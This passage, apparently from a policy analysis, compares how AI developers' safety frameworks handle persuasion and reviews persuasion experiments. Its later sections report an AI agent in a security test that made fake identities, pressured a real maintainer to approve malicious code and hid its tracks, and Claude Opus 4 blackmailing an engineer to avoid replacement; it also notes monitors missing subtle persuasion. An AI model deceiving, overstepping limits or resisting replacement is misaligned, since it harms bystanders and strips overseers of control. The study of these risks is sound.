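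This defence is reasonable when a model pushes staff towards something they can recognise as harmful, but it is weaker when the model's advice sounds like ordinary judgement. If a model convinces a manager to postpone its retirement because customers would suffer, she has no reason to report the conversation, and her superiors have no reason to look for it.

The shared test may also be less useful than it seems. Google DeepMind designs its tests around specific scenarios of harm, and scenarios about people outside the company may reveal little about its own engineers. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) presents the company's new findings as evidence about AI "being misused", which suggests that the misuse label influences what its researchers study. Google DeepMind could add a study of its own staff without reclassifying manipulation. It would then need a rule for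 passing the result to the people who assess misalignment, because they could otherwise see a good score for stealth and miss a bad one for manipulation.

### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic appears never to have tracked persuasion. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect a month after OpenAI's change, set thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research, and listed cyberattacks as a capability to investigate. Anthropic mentioned persuasion only in a footnote, where it recognised that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, said that it was consulting experts, and judged the capability "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments". The policy's later changelog, which goes back to the first version in 2023, lists no persuasion threshold as added or dropped.

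The footnote gives a clearer reason than OpenAI gave. Anthropic left persuasion out because it didn't understand the capability well enough, and it didn't suggest that the harm was too small. That reason could stop applying as research improves. However, Anthropic did not add persuasion to the list that included cyberattacks, which it had created for investigating capabilities whose thresholds were still unclear.

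Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.0 has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for automated research, and one for high-stakes sabotage opportunities. By version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, the last of these had been renamed "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". The footnote on persuasion was gone, and no threshold had replaced it.

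The threshold for misaligned systems depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to act on their own and to deceive. Anthropic worries that such a system could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. It expects this risk to matter first inside AI companies, where models might interfere with the training and deployment of their successors and with the evidence about their own safety.

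Once a model meets this description, Anthropic thinks its developer should make a strong argument that the model will not commit such sabotage. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument should draw on some combination of the following:

- restrictions on access, together with code review
- tests that show the model can't carry out irreversible sabotage
- monitoring or limits on internal use
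- evidence that the model has no propensity to "deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users"

Anthropic thus treats manipulation as part of an argument about misalignment, which is a third option besides giving it its own category or leaving it out. Anthropic was already moving in this direction before the rewrite. On 10 February it published a Sabotage Risk Report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 because it was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a research threshold. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with misaligned goals.

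### What Anthropic's approach adds, and what it misses

Anthropic considers how much people depend on a model and what the model has access to, so it does not need to find a level of persuasive skill that would cover the popular assistant without also covering nearly every other chatbot. A moderately persuasive model would deserve attention if it drafted the safety reports on its successor, but not if it recommended films.

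Anthropic also addresses a risk that Mowshowitz mentions in passing, that a persuasive model could mislead the people who test it. Anthropic notes that models at the threshold for automated research might be doing much of the analysis behind a company's risk assessments and might be good at manipulation. It wants developers to consider carefully whether a model has tampered with key evidence, and to hold the argument for safety to a very high standard. Neither OpenAI's version 2 nor Google DeepMind's manipulation level contains a comparable warning about the assessment itself.

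Anthropic asks for evidence about a model's tendencies, but not for a measurement of how persuasive the model is. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards, and Anthropic concedes that its models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. If the evidence about tendencies is doubtful, a developer would want to know how much damage the model could do through persuasion, but the policy doesn't require the developer to find out.

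Another weakness in Anthropic's treatment of irreversible sabotage is the claim that it "would generally mean unnoticed" sabotage, presumably because people who notice a problem will fix it. That assumption is fair for a flaw hidden in code, but Mowshowitz disputes it for persuasion. The managers knew about the assistant's fault and still postponed its retirement twice.

Anthropic's threshold also depends on the severity of the harm. It covers sabotage that makes a global catastrophe more likely, so it would not apply to two postponements unless the fault itself was dangerous. If an assistant had already reached the threshold through its access and the trust people placed in it, its habit of slanting answers could still be evidence of a tendency to manipulate.

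The obligations are also weaker than they look. The requirement for a strong argument is a recommendation to the whole industry, which Anthropic expects to meet but says it can't commit to following unilaterally. It plans to describe its models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall level of risk in Risk Reports, which it promises every three to six months.

These reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. If Anthropic determines that such a model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. This is closer to what the critics want than a rule that starts with external release, though the model may have been advising staff for some time before Anthropic decides this.

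Anthropic does less than Google DeepMind about propaganda. It has no threshold for a user who wants to manipulate an electorate, and relies instead on its usage policy and its research on societal effects. Its position on propaganda resembles OpenAI's.

### Separate risks in the EU code

The EU code helps developers of general-purpose models show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists harmful manipulation and loss of control as separate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. A company that follows the code can't use its own criteria to exclude manipulation, as OpenAI did in its Preparedness Framework.

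Listing manipulation and loss of control separately doesn't have to create a gap. A model that talks an engineer into switching off its monitor uses manipulation to bring about a loss of control, so a careful developer could examine it under both headings. But a less careful developer could miss such a case by considering only propaganda under manipulation and only escape attempts under loss of control, and assuming that each analysis covered what the other left out.

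OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is closer to the less careful approach, since OpenAI covers propaganda and stealthy models in separate entries and doesn't connect them.

Developers also differ in where they document their compliance with the code. The GovAI reviewer observes that Anthropic and OpenAI published separate documents to satisfy the Californian and European rules, while Google DeepMind appears to rely on its main framework, a practice the reviewer tentatively prefers. There is a good argument for that practice in the case of manipulation. If a company covers manipulation in a compliance document but makes decisions about misaligned models under another policy, the people who work on one can more easily overlook the other. Anthropic says it will use separate documents wherever the law requires more than its policy covers, which may well include manipulation.

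### The arrangements compared

The table shows how the three arrangements would apply to cases from the dispute. The entries are interpretations of the rules, since no developer has published a decision on any of these cases.

| Case | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government uses a model to spread propaganda | Manipulation level, if the harm would be severe | No threshold; the usage policy applies | Harmful manipulation |
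| An agent talks an engineer into switching off its monitor | Stealth level, if persuasion counts as getting round oversight | Threshold for misaligned systems, if the agent has enough access and autonomy | Loss of control, and arguably manipulation |
| A popular assistant slants its advice about its own retirement | Probably neither level | Evidence of a tendency to manipulate, if the assistant has already reached the threshold | Either risk in principle, but the harm is probably too small |

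The propagandist is the only case that Google DeepMind's manipulation category clearly covers, and it is the case that least worried the critics who raised loss of control with OpenAI. Anthropic has no such category but has a better answer to the case of the agent. Whether a developer has a manipulation category is therefore a poor guide to whether it has dealt with the objection. It matters more whether the people who judge a model's alignment have to consider its influence over staff, and whether they have any measurements to use.

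An assistant that flatters its users is hard to place in any of the three frameworks. That may be right, because a framework for catastrophes shouldn't cover every such model. But the same behaviour would be much more serious in a model that advised on its successor's safety tests, and only Anthropic's threshold takes account of the model's role.

A developer could combine the two companies' methods by measuring manipulation regularly, as Google DeepMind does, and requiring whoever writes the argument about misalignment to use the results, as Anthropic's approach would allow. The participants could include people who work with the model every day. This would take modest extra work for a company that already runs both kinds of assessment, but tests on a developer's own staff would need their consent and might have too few participants to detect anything but a large effect.

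### Whether OpenAI's old category would have been enough

Restoring version 1's persuasion category would have given the critics part of this. OpenAI would have had to keep measuring persuasion, and the old levels didn't have the restriction that comes with Google DeepMind's misuse label. At the Critical level, OpenAI would also have needed evidence about the model's own conduct before continuing development, a condition Google DeepMind doesn't attach to its manipulation level.

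However, the protection would have come late. OpenAI needed no such evidence for a model below Critical, and its staff could presumably have kept working with a model at High. An agent that could persuade most of the engineers on one team would probably have been rated below High, and OpenAI could have released it.

Keeping the old category would therefore have addressed the complaint that OpenAI had stopped measuring persuasion, but not the complaint that it had overlooked a misaligned model's influence on the people around it. To address the second complaint, OpenAI would have needed a different test that measured a model's influence on OpenAI's own staff, and a rule that applied the result to internal use well before a model could sway a country.

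## How persuasive models are, and with whom

The critics' objection matters only if a model can persuade the engineers, managers and officials who make decisions about it. Testing models on such people would give the best evidence, but two large experiments from 2026 recruited members of the public. The results leave little doubt that current models are good at changing minds in conversation. It is less clear how well they would persuade someone who knows the subject and can ask a colleague.

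### AI against debaters and canvassers

In 2025 there was still good evidence for doubting that models were more persuasive than humans. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports a survey experiment with 5,267 participants in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no consistent advantage over human persuasion on immigration, transgender rights or the minimum wage.

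In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used newer models and much stronger human opponents. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people to persuade and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

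The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. All except the ordinary survey workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
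|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 | About three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Choice of topics and about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Two further four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

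AI moved people by about 13 points on average. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the groups of humans. These effects are impressive, but far below the Critical level in version 1 of OpenAI's framework.

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for Save the Children each tried to persuade people to give the charity part of a real £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the model raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

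AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

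A developer could therefore limit how much a model writes to anyone deciding about its permissions or future. But the restricted model was still about as persuasive as a coached elite debater, so the limit would reduce the danger without removing it.

The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

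The fading of a model's persuasive effect is little reassurance once an engineer has handed over a password, but it is more reassuring if managers have to stay convinced for months. Hackenburg and colleagues want researchers to study whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, used Gemini 3 Pro and included 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. It covered public policy, finance and health.

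The researchers divided participants into three groups. Two groups talked to a model with a covert goal, such as steering them towards the riskier of two investment funds. For one of these groups, they told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or false urgency, and for the other they told it not to deceive people or make up facts. The control group read information cards that also favoured one side.

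To measure belief, the researchers checked whether people who were neutral or already leaned the model's way became much more convinced, and whether people who leaned the other way changed sides. They also measured behaviour. In the policy studies, participants could sign a petition and donate some of their bonus to a campaign group. In finance, they could ask to see an adviser and stake money on their chosen investment. In health, they could ask for advice and spend their bonus on a food supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants didn't know that when they chose.

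The table shows odds ratios comparing the model with the information cards. A ratio of 1 means the two did equally well, and a higher ratio means the model did better. The first figure in each cell is for the model told to manipulate, and the second is for the model told not to deceive. An asterisk marks a result that is statistically compatible with no difference.

| Measure | Public policy | Finance | Health |
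|---|---|---|---|
| Became much more convinced | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04* / 0.73 |
| Changed sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79* |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20* / 1.16* | 1.07* / 1.05* |
| Gave up or staked money | 1.25* / 1.25* | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16* / 1.02* |

In finance, 35 per cent of the people who could change sides did so after reading the cards, 65 per cent after talking to the manipulative model, and 62 per cent after talking to the model told not to deceive. In health, the model told not to deceive was worse than the cards at making people more convinced. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made it less engaging on health, where participants found it repetitive. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users.

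Behaviour changed less than belief. Talking to either model made people more likely to sign a petition and to invest money, but neither model had a clear effect on donations or health behaviour. The charity experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues shows that AI can change behaviour, so the results probably depend a good deal on what people are asked to do and how.

The model that was told not to deceive particularly interests the critics, because it had a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate. In the policy conversations, 8.8 per cent of its replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 30.3 per cent for the other model, yet the two had similar effects on belief and behaviour. A monitor that looked only for threats, guilt and false urgency could therefore miss an effective persuader. It might also misjudge the tactics it found, since the study's automated judge agreed with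 human raters on only 57 per cent of a set of deliberately difficult examples.

A developer can't infer much about one setting from results in another. Results differed across the three subjects, and in 22 of 24 comparisons participants in India responded differently from those in Britain or the United States. King, presenting the study for Google DeepMind, also warns that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

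### From survey participants to an engineer

Suppose a coding agent asks an engineer for access to a server it doesn't need. To succeed, it needs her to read its case, find it convincing and act on it. The experiments provide more evidence about some of these steps than others.

Hackenburg and colleagues admit that it is difficult to get 14 minutes of someone's attention outside a paid survey, which limits what their results show about voters. But an engineer may spend hours a day exchanging text with an agent because her job requires it, and she will probably read what it writes. In this respect, the experiments may underestimate a model's influence at work.

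A shift in an engineer's opinion matters only if it changes her decision. If she would grant access when more than 50 per cent in favour, a shift of 13 points would change her decision if she started at 40, but not if she started at 15. An average effect of this size is therefore most dangerous where people are undecided. They may be undecided about many permission requests, but few engineers would be undecided about copying a model's weights to an unknown server.

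Her knowledge should help, though perhaps less than one would hope. In the policy experiments, AI outperformed human persuaders by 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and by 7.0 points among those who knew less. These gaps don't show how far AI moved each group. Knowing a lot about a public issue is also different from having built the system the agent is trying to enter.

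Medicine offers more direct evidence on experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced ones. Experience helped a lot, but even very experienced readers often followed bad advice on a subject they knew thoroughly. The radiologists saw only a suggested rating, so the study tested their trust in a machine and did not test how they would respond to its arguments.

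Questioning the model may not protect her either. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* reports on research in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4, now an old model, to analyse a business case. When the consultants challenged its recommendation, the model added more figures in support. If they persisted, it apologised and flattered them but kept to its conclusion. Walsh gives no figure for how many gave in, so this is better evidence that professionals will face such pressure than that it works on them.

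The largest difference between the engineer and the participants is what they stand to lose. A participant could lose a pound or two, while an engineer who helps a model escape could lose her job, and the consequences for others might be far worse. She would presumably be much more careful with a request that looked dangerous. But if she approves twenty requests a day and the model's request looks like the others, she may give it no more thought than a participant gave to a petition.

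She may also expect the model to mislead her. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 Americans, ChatGPT was less persuasive when correcting misconceptions about economics if people had been warned of its political bias. Training may also help her resist persuasion. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) found that people who took part in a role-playing exercise on how language models learn were less likely to give in to persuasive AI.

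But warnings don't always work. The BCG Henderson Institute reports that in an earlier experiment, people who used GPT-4 for a business problem beyond its abilities did 23 per cent worse than those without it. Even users who had been warned about wrong answers didn't challenge its output. A general warning that models make mistakes may be too vague to help someone decide which answer to doubt.

Levy and colleagues surveyed eight researchers, who disagreed widely about how effective this kind of persuasion would be.

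### Trust in a model whose advice is hard to check

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) resembles real work more closely because participants consulted the same assistant several times. They answered 30 difficult questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor and could change their answers. The researchers varied whether the AI assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

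When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a reliable assistant 67 per cent of the time and an unreliable one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, they followed the consistently wrong assistant 48 per cent of the time, no less often than the consistently right one. They tended to trust the assistant from the start and lost that trust only when they saw evidence of its mistakes.

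An engineer gets feedback on much of an agent's work because she can test its code. She gets far less feedback on whether an agent would behave well with wider permissions, or whether one line of safety research is more promising than another. The agent may therefore use the trust it earned on testable work to influence her decisions on questions like these, where she can't check its advice.

The first experiment by Jones and colleagues suggests that a model could mislead people after giving them good advice. Assistants that had given correct advice in four conversations could then persuade people of a false answer in the fifth. Only 24 participants were in this group, all of them psychology undergraduates, so the result needs repeating with professionals. But it shows why a good record isn't enough reason to trust a model whose aims may differ on the question that matters.

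Longer contact could make the engineer more or less vulnerable. After a year she may have learned where the agent is unreliable, or she may have stopped checking because it is usually right. Five conversations are too few to show which is more likely.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that people in medicine defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations of its reasoning don't reliably prevent this. The same problem could arise with an AI system that makes 37 factual claims in one conversation. Checking them all at five minutes each would take about three hours, so most people would check a few and trust the rest.

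### Colleagues, records and rival advice

Participants in the policy experiments decided alone after hearing one side. In a company or a ministry, someone else often has to agree to a decision, and may have a reason to argue against it.

In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. Those who consulted ChatGPT became overconfident and made less accurate forecasts than before, while those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and their forecasts improved. The test covered only one share, and nobody had told ChatGPT to mislead the participants, but the result supports making decisions jointly, provided the colleagues don't all rely on the same assistant.

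Requiring an agent to make its requests in writing could also help, because a reviewer who has never worked with it could then compare its reasons with the facts. A delay might help too, since the effects of persuasion fade. But Hackenburg and colleagues measured the decline only after several months, so their results don't show how much a week's delay would help.

The study of the consultants recommends checking a model's claims outside the chat and having other AI systems criticise its output. A rival's model could be useful because it is less likely to share the first model's aims. A second copy of the same model would be much less independent, and a critic that reads only the first model's account may repeat its omissions.

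These measures take time, and companies adopt AI partly to save time. A developer might reasonably require two informed reviewers before an agent gets access to its training systems, but it couldn't require them for every suggestion an assistant makes. Persuasion is therefore most likely to succeed in decisions that seem too minor for a second opinion.

### What a sceptic and a critic may each conclude

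A sceptic can accept all these results and still think OpenAI was right to leave persuasion out of its framework. Neither large experiment shows a model talking an informed insider into a dangerous act. Most of the effect on opinions disappears within months, behaviour often changes less than belief, and a company can require a second approval where the stakes are high. The differences between the results in finance, policy and health also suggest that nobody can yet measure persuasion well enough to set a threshold.

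The critic can answer that models are now more persuasive than very skilled people and don't need obvious manipulation to be effective. Radiologists and consultants have also followed wrong answers from AI, or what they took to be AI, in their own fields. A misaligned model also wouldn't need to persuade most engineers. If it asked 20 of them for access and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of agreeing, it would have about a 64 per cent chance of persuading at least one (1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64).

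These numbers are invented, and they also support the sceptic's case. If each engineer who refused had a one in ten chance of reporting the request, there would be about an 86 per cent chance that at least one did. A model that asked openly for something suspicious would probably be caught. It would do better with requests that nobody thought worth reporting, which we learn least about from these experiments.

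On balance, the evidence is a good reason to measure persuasion, as the critics want, but a weaker reason to hold a model back because of its score. OpenAI could no longer plausibly defend omitting persuasion by saying that models aren't persuasive enough to worry about. It could still say that nobody has shown that a 13-point shift in a stranger's opinion can lead to a loss of control. That would justify having no threshold yet, but not leaving persuasion out of the Research Categories.

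Both large experiments also leave part of the critics' case untested. The researchers chose what the model should argue for, so neither experiment shows whether a model would try to persuade anyone for its own ends.

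## Whether models have persuaded people for ends of their own

A persuasive model poses the danger critics describe only if it sometimes tries to persuade people without being asked. In the clearest case so far, an AI agent in a July 2026 security test pressured a real person who had no part in the test. However, the agent did this to finish its assignment, and there is no sign that it was trying to protect itself or gain power. The best-known cases of models resisting replacement come from fictional scenarios.

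### Pressure on a software maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangers. In July 2026 it was measuring how well seven models could attack simulated computer networks. In each run it asked an agent to find a protected piece of data and left the agent to work alone. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the test in 10 of 122 runs, taking 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

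Seventeen of these actions came from Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that only approved organisations can use, and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs. Sol overstepped in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence.

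That agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and offer to change. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered carrying on under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the change. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm but said the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases.

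Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or told it not to. OpenAI notes that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't explain how the agents could use the open internet. UK AISI had not thought such a warning necessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, UK AISI had also set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed it could not succeed within the rules. Nearly impossible tasks probably encourage such behaviour, but agents also overstepped in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

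### Whose end the agent served

The agent sought the maintainer's approval to get data that UK AISI had asked for. In that sense, the testers set the goal and the agent chose only how to pursue it. UK AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. A sceptic could reasonably see the incident as a badly specified test that showed no sign of the model having aims of its own.

Even so, it supports the first step of the critics' argument, that a model without direct means can try to act through people. The agent turned to the maintainer after its first attempts on the network failed. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that almost any goal gives a system reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, since both help it achieve the goal. If he is right, an ordinary assignment could lead a model to look for allies or resist being replaced, even without a separate drive to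 survive.

Still, an agent that deceives people to complete an assignment should be easier to control than one with a lasting aim. Its reason to deceive ends with the assignment, and whoever sets the assignment can forbid certain methods, though that helps only if the agent obeys.

### Replaying the attack

In the incident, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas" and treated them as part of the exercise. If it really took them for fictional characters, the incident is weaker evidence of how it would treat an engineer it works with.

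Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation for UK AISI by replaying the incident in a simulation. On long tasks, an agent works from a summary of its work so far. They took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious change and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, or that the agent was on the real internet. They then either let the agent carry on or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

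After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in only 3 of 25 runs. An explicit ban might work better in a model's main instructions, which is where developers would more often put one, as Järviniemi and colleagues point out.

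A simple misunderstanding doesn't explain these results well, because the model could answer correctly when asked. Järviniemi and colleagues think it engaged in "motivated reasoning", here meaning reasoning that wrongly concludes that the current approach is acceptable. They compiled 15 types of clearly invalid justification that Mythos 5 and other models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. All of them favored the view that the maintainer was simulated. Honest confusion would presumably also produce some bad arguments that the maintainer was real.

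Like Mythos 5, five of the six other models in the comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, in Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. These large differences suggest that developers can train models to behave better. However, Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Opus 5.5 did well partly because it more often recognised that someone might be testing its alignment.

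The replays measure how often a model continues with an attack, but not how often it would pressure or deceive a person during it, which matters most in the dispute over persuasion.

UK AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, which might well have stopped the agent before it reached the maintainer. The incident is therefore a poor guide to what the public version of a model would do to a software project. But the filters offer less reassurance about persuasion in general, because they are designed to catch cyberattacks, not to stop an agent from writing to a manager about its computing budget.

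The attempt failed, which is encouraging, but it was only one attempt. An agent with a one in five chance of persuading a maintainer would still fail four times out of five. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* summarises later simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity of this general kind more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

The incident also doesn't show much of a gap in OpenAI's framework, even though it is the strongest evidence that models manipulate people without being told to. The manipulation was part of a cyberattack, and OpenAI still tracks the risk of cyberattacks.

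### Claude Opus 4 and its replacement

Anthropic had tested something closer to the critics' scenario a year earlier. Its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's safety tests, includes scenarios in which the model could try to avoid being replaced.

In one group of tests, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model could read emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Even when the emails said that the new system was more capable and shared Claude's values, it did so in 84 per cent of runs.

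Anthropic added that the model strongly preferred ethical ways of arguing for its survival, such as emailing pleas to key decision-makers. The blackmail scenario excluded these options by design, so the model could only threaten the engineer or accept its replacement.

The pleas are more relevant to persuasion than the threats, because a plea depends on changing someone's mind. Blackmail relies on what the model has found out about the engineer and doesn't require skilled writing. If Anthropic's product managers had received such a plea from a real model, they might have been moved by it, or at least thought it worth discussing.

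But the decision-makers were fictional, so the tests can't show whether a plea would have persuaded anyone. The 84 per cent figure is for blackmail, not pleas. Anthropic had also told the model to think about its goals and placed evidence of an affair in its inbox when it would be useful, so a model that has learned from a great deal of fiction might have continued the story in the obvious way. Anthropic considered such extreme actions rare and difficult to elicit in the finished model, though more common than in earlier ones, and did not think they reflected its behaviour in ordinary contexts.

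In *Agentic Misalignment*, a study Anthropic published in June 2025, Lynch and colleagues ran similar scenarios with 16 models from several developers and found that models other than Claude also resorted to blackmail. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the scenario was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. This counts against the idea that the model was only playing along with a story. But what a model writes about its situation may not be a reliable guide to why it acts, as the replays with Mythos 5 later showed.

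Anthropic has since reported that none of its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) onwards resorted to blackmail in this evaluation. This is a considerable improvement, and it suggests that making models more capable does not inevitably lead to blackmail. But by then the scenario was famous, and newer models had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, according to its system card. A perfect score may therefore overstate how well a model would behave if it believed that a real company was about to replace it.

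The Claude Opus 4 tests come closer than the July incident to showing a model acting for an end of its own, because nobody had asked it to stay in service. They also show that a model may try to influence the people who decide its future. They provide little evidence of how often this would happen without a prompt about goals and a threat of replacement, or of whether a real manager would give in.

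### GPT-4o's return to ChatGPT

Real people did keep a model in use in August 2025. On 7 August, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu. Many users protested. Some had built their working routines around GPT-4o, some thought GPT-5 was worse, and others missed GPT-4o's warmth or regarded it as a friend. About a day later, Altman said that paying subscribers would be able to use GPT-4o again. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, despite further protests.

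GPT-4o was deployed to help the people who talked to it, and over many conversations some of them became attached to it. Their complaints extended its use by about six months. The critics' route to loss of control through continued deployment would look like this to an outside observer, and it required no threats or false identity.

There is no good evidence, however, that GPT-4o was trying to bring this about. OpenAI withdrew it with almost no warning, so the model had little chance to prepare its users for the decision. The largest protests began after it had disappeared from their menus, and users could explain for themselves what they missed.

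Ordinary training is enough to explain much of the attachment. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. The company later said it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other influences that had limited flattery. Such training can make people attached to a model even if the model never planned it.

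The closest thing to evidence of a strategy comes from Adele Lopez's essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). Lopez collected online posts by users whose chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, had adopted a persona and encouraged them to spread it or to campaign for AI rights. But the users chose what to post, and their own prompts may have led the model to adopt the persona, so the posts can't show that GPT-4o generally sought allies or that it caused the protests in August.

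It matters whether users' attachment to GPT-4o was an effect of its design or part of a strategy by the model, because a model with a strategy would adapt to what OpenAI did next. If users had only grown fond of its pleasant manner, many would move to a warmer successor. A model trying to stay in service would have reason to criticise the successor and remind users of what they would lose. OpenAI did make later versions of GPT-5 warmer, and when it announced GPT-4o's final retirement, it said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

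That figure fits the simpler explanation, although it understates how attached some people remained, because GPT-4o was no longer the default and only paying customers could select it. With hundreds of millions of users, 0.1 per cent is still a few hundred thousand people.

The episode should worry developers even if GPT-4o had no aim, because a misaligned model could benefit from such a delay in its retirement without having planned it. But OpenAI never lost control of GPT-4o. The company chose to restore the model for commercial and other ordinary reasons, and was still able to retire it later.

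Version 1's persuasion category would have helped little here, because users can become attached to a model that isn't unusually persuasive. A developer would learn more by asking regular users how they would feel about losing the model.

### How often it happens in ordinary use

UK AISI saw no clear indication of behaviour like that of July 2026 outside testing. Anthropic looked for comparable cases after four earlier incidents in which a misconfigured security test had given its models real internet access. It scanned a large set of transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The scan did not cover UK AISI's incident.

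OpenAI has also reported progress on everyday work. Its system card for Astra describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that staff had given to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. This comparison doesn't show how often either model misbehaved, and OpenAI acknowledges that such results are a limited guide to a model's behaviour elsewhere when the model is aware of being tested. Astra's poor results in UK AISI's simulations are another reason for caution, because a model can behave better than its predecessor on routine coding but worse on a difficult hacking task.

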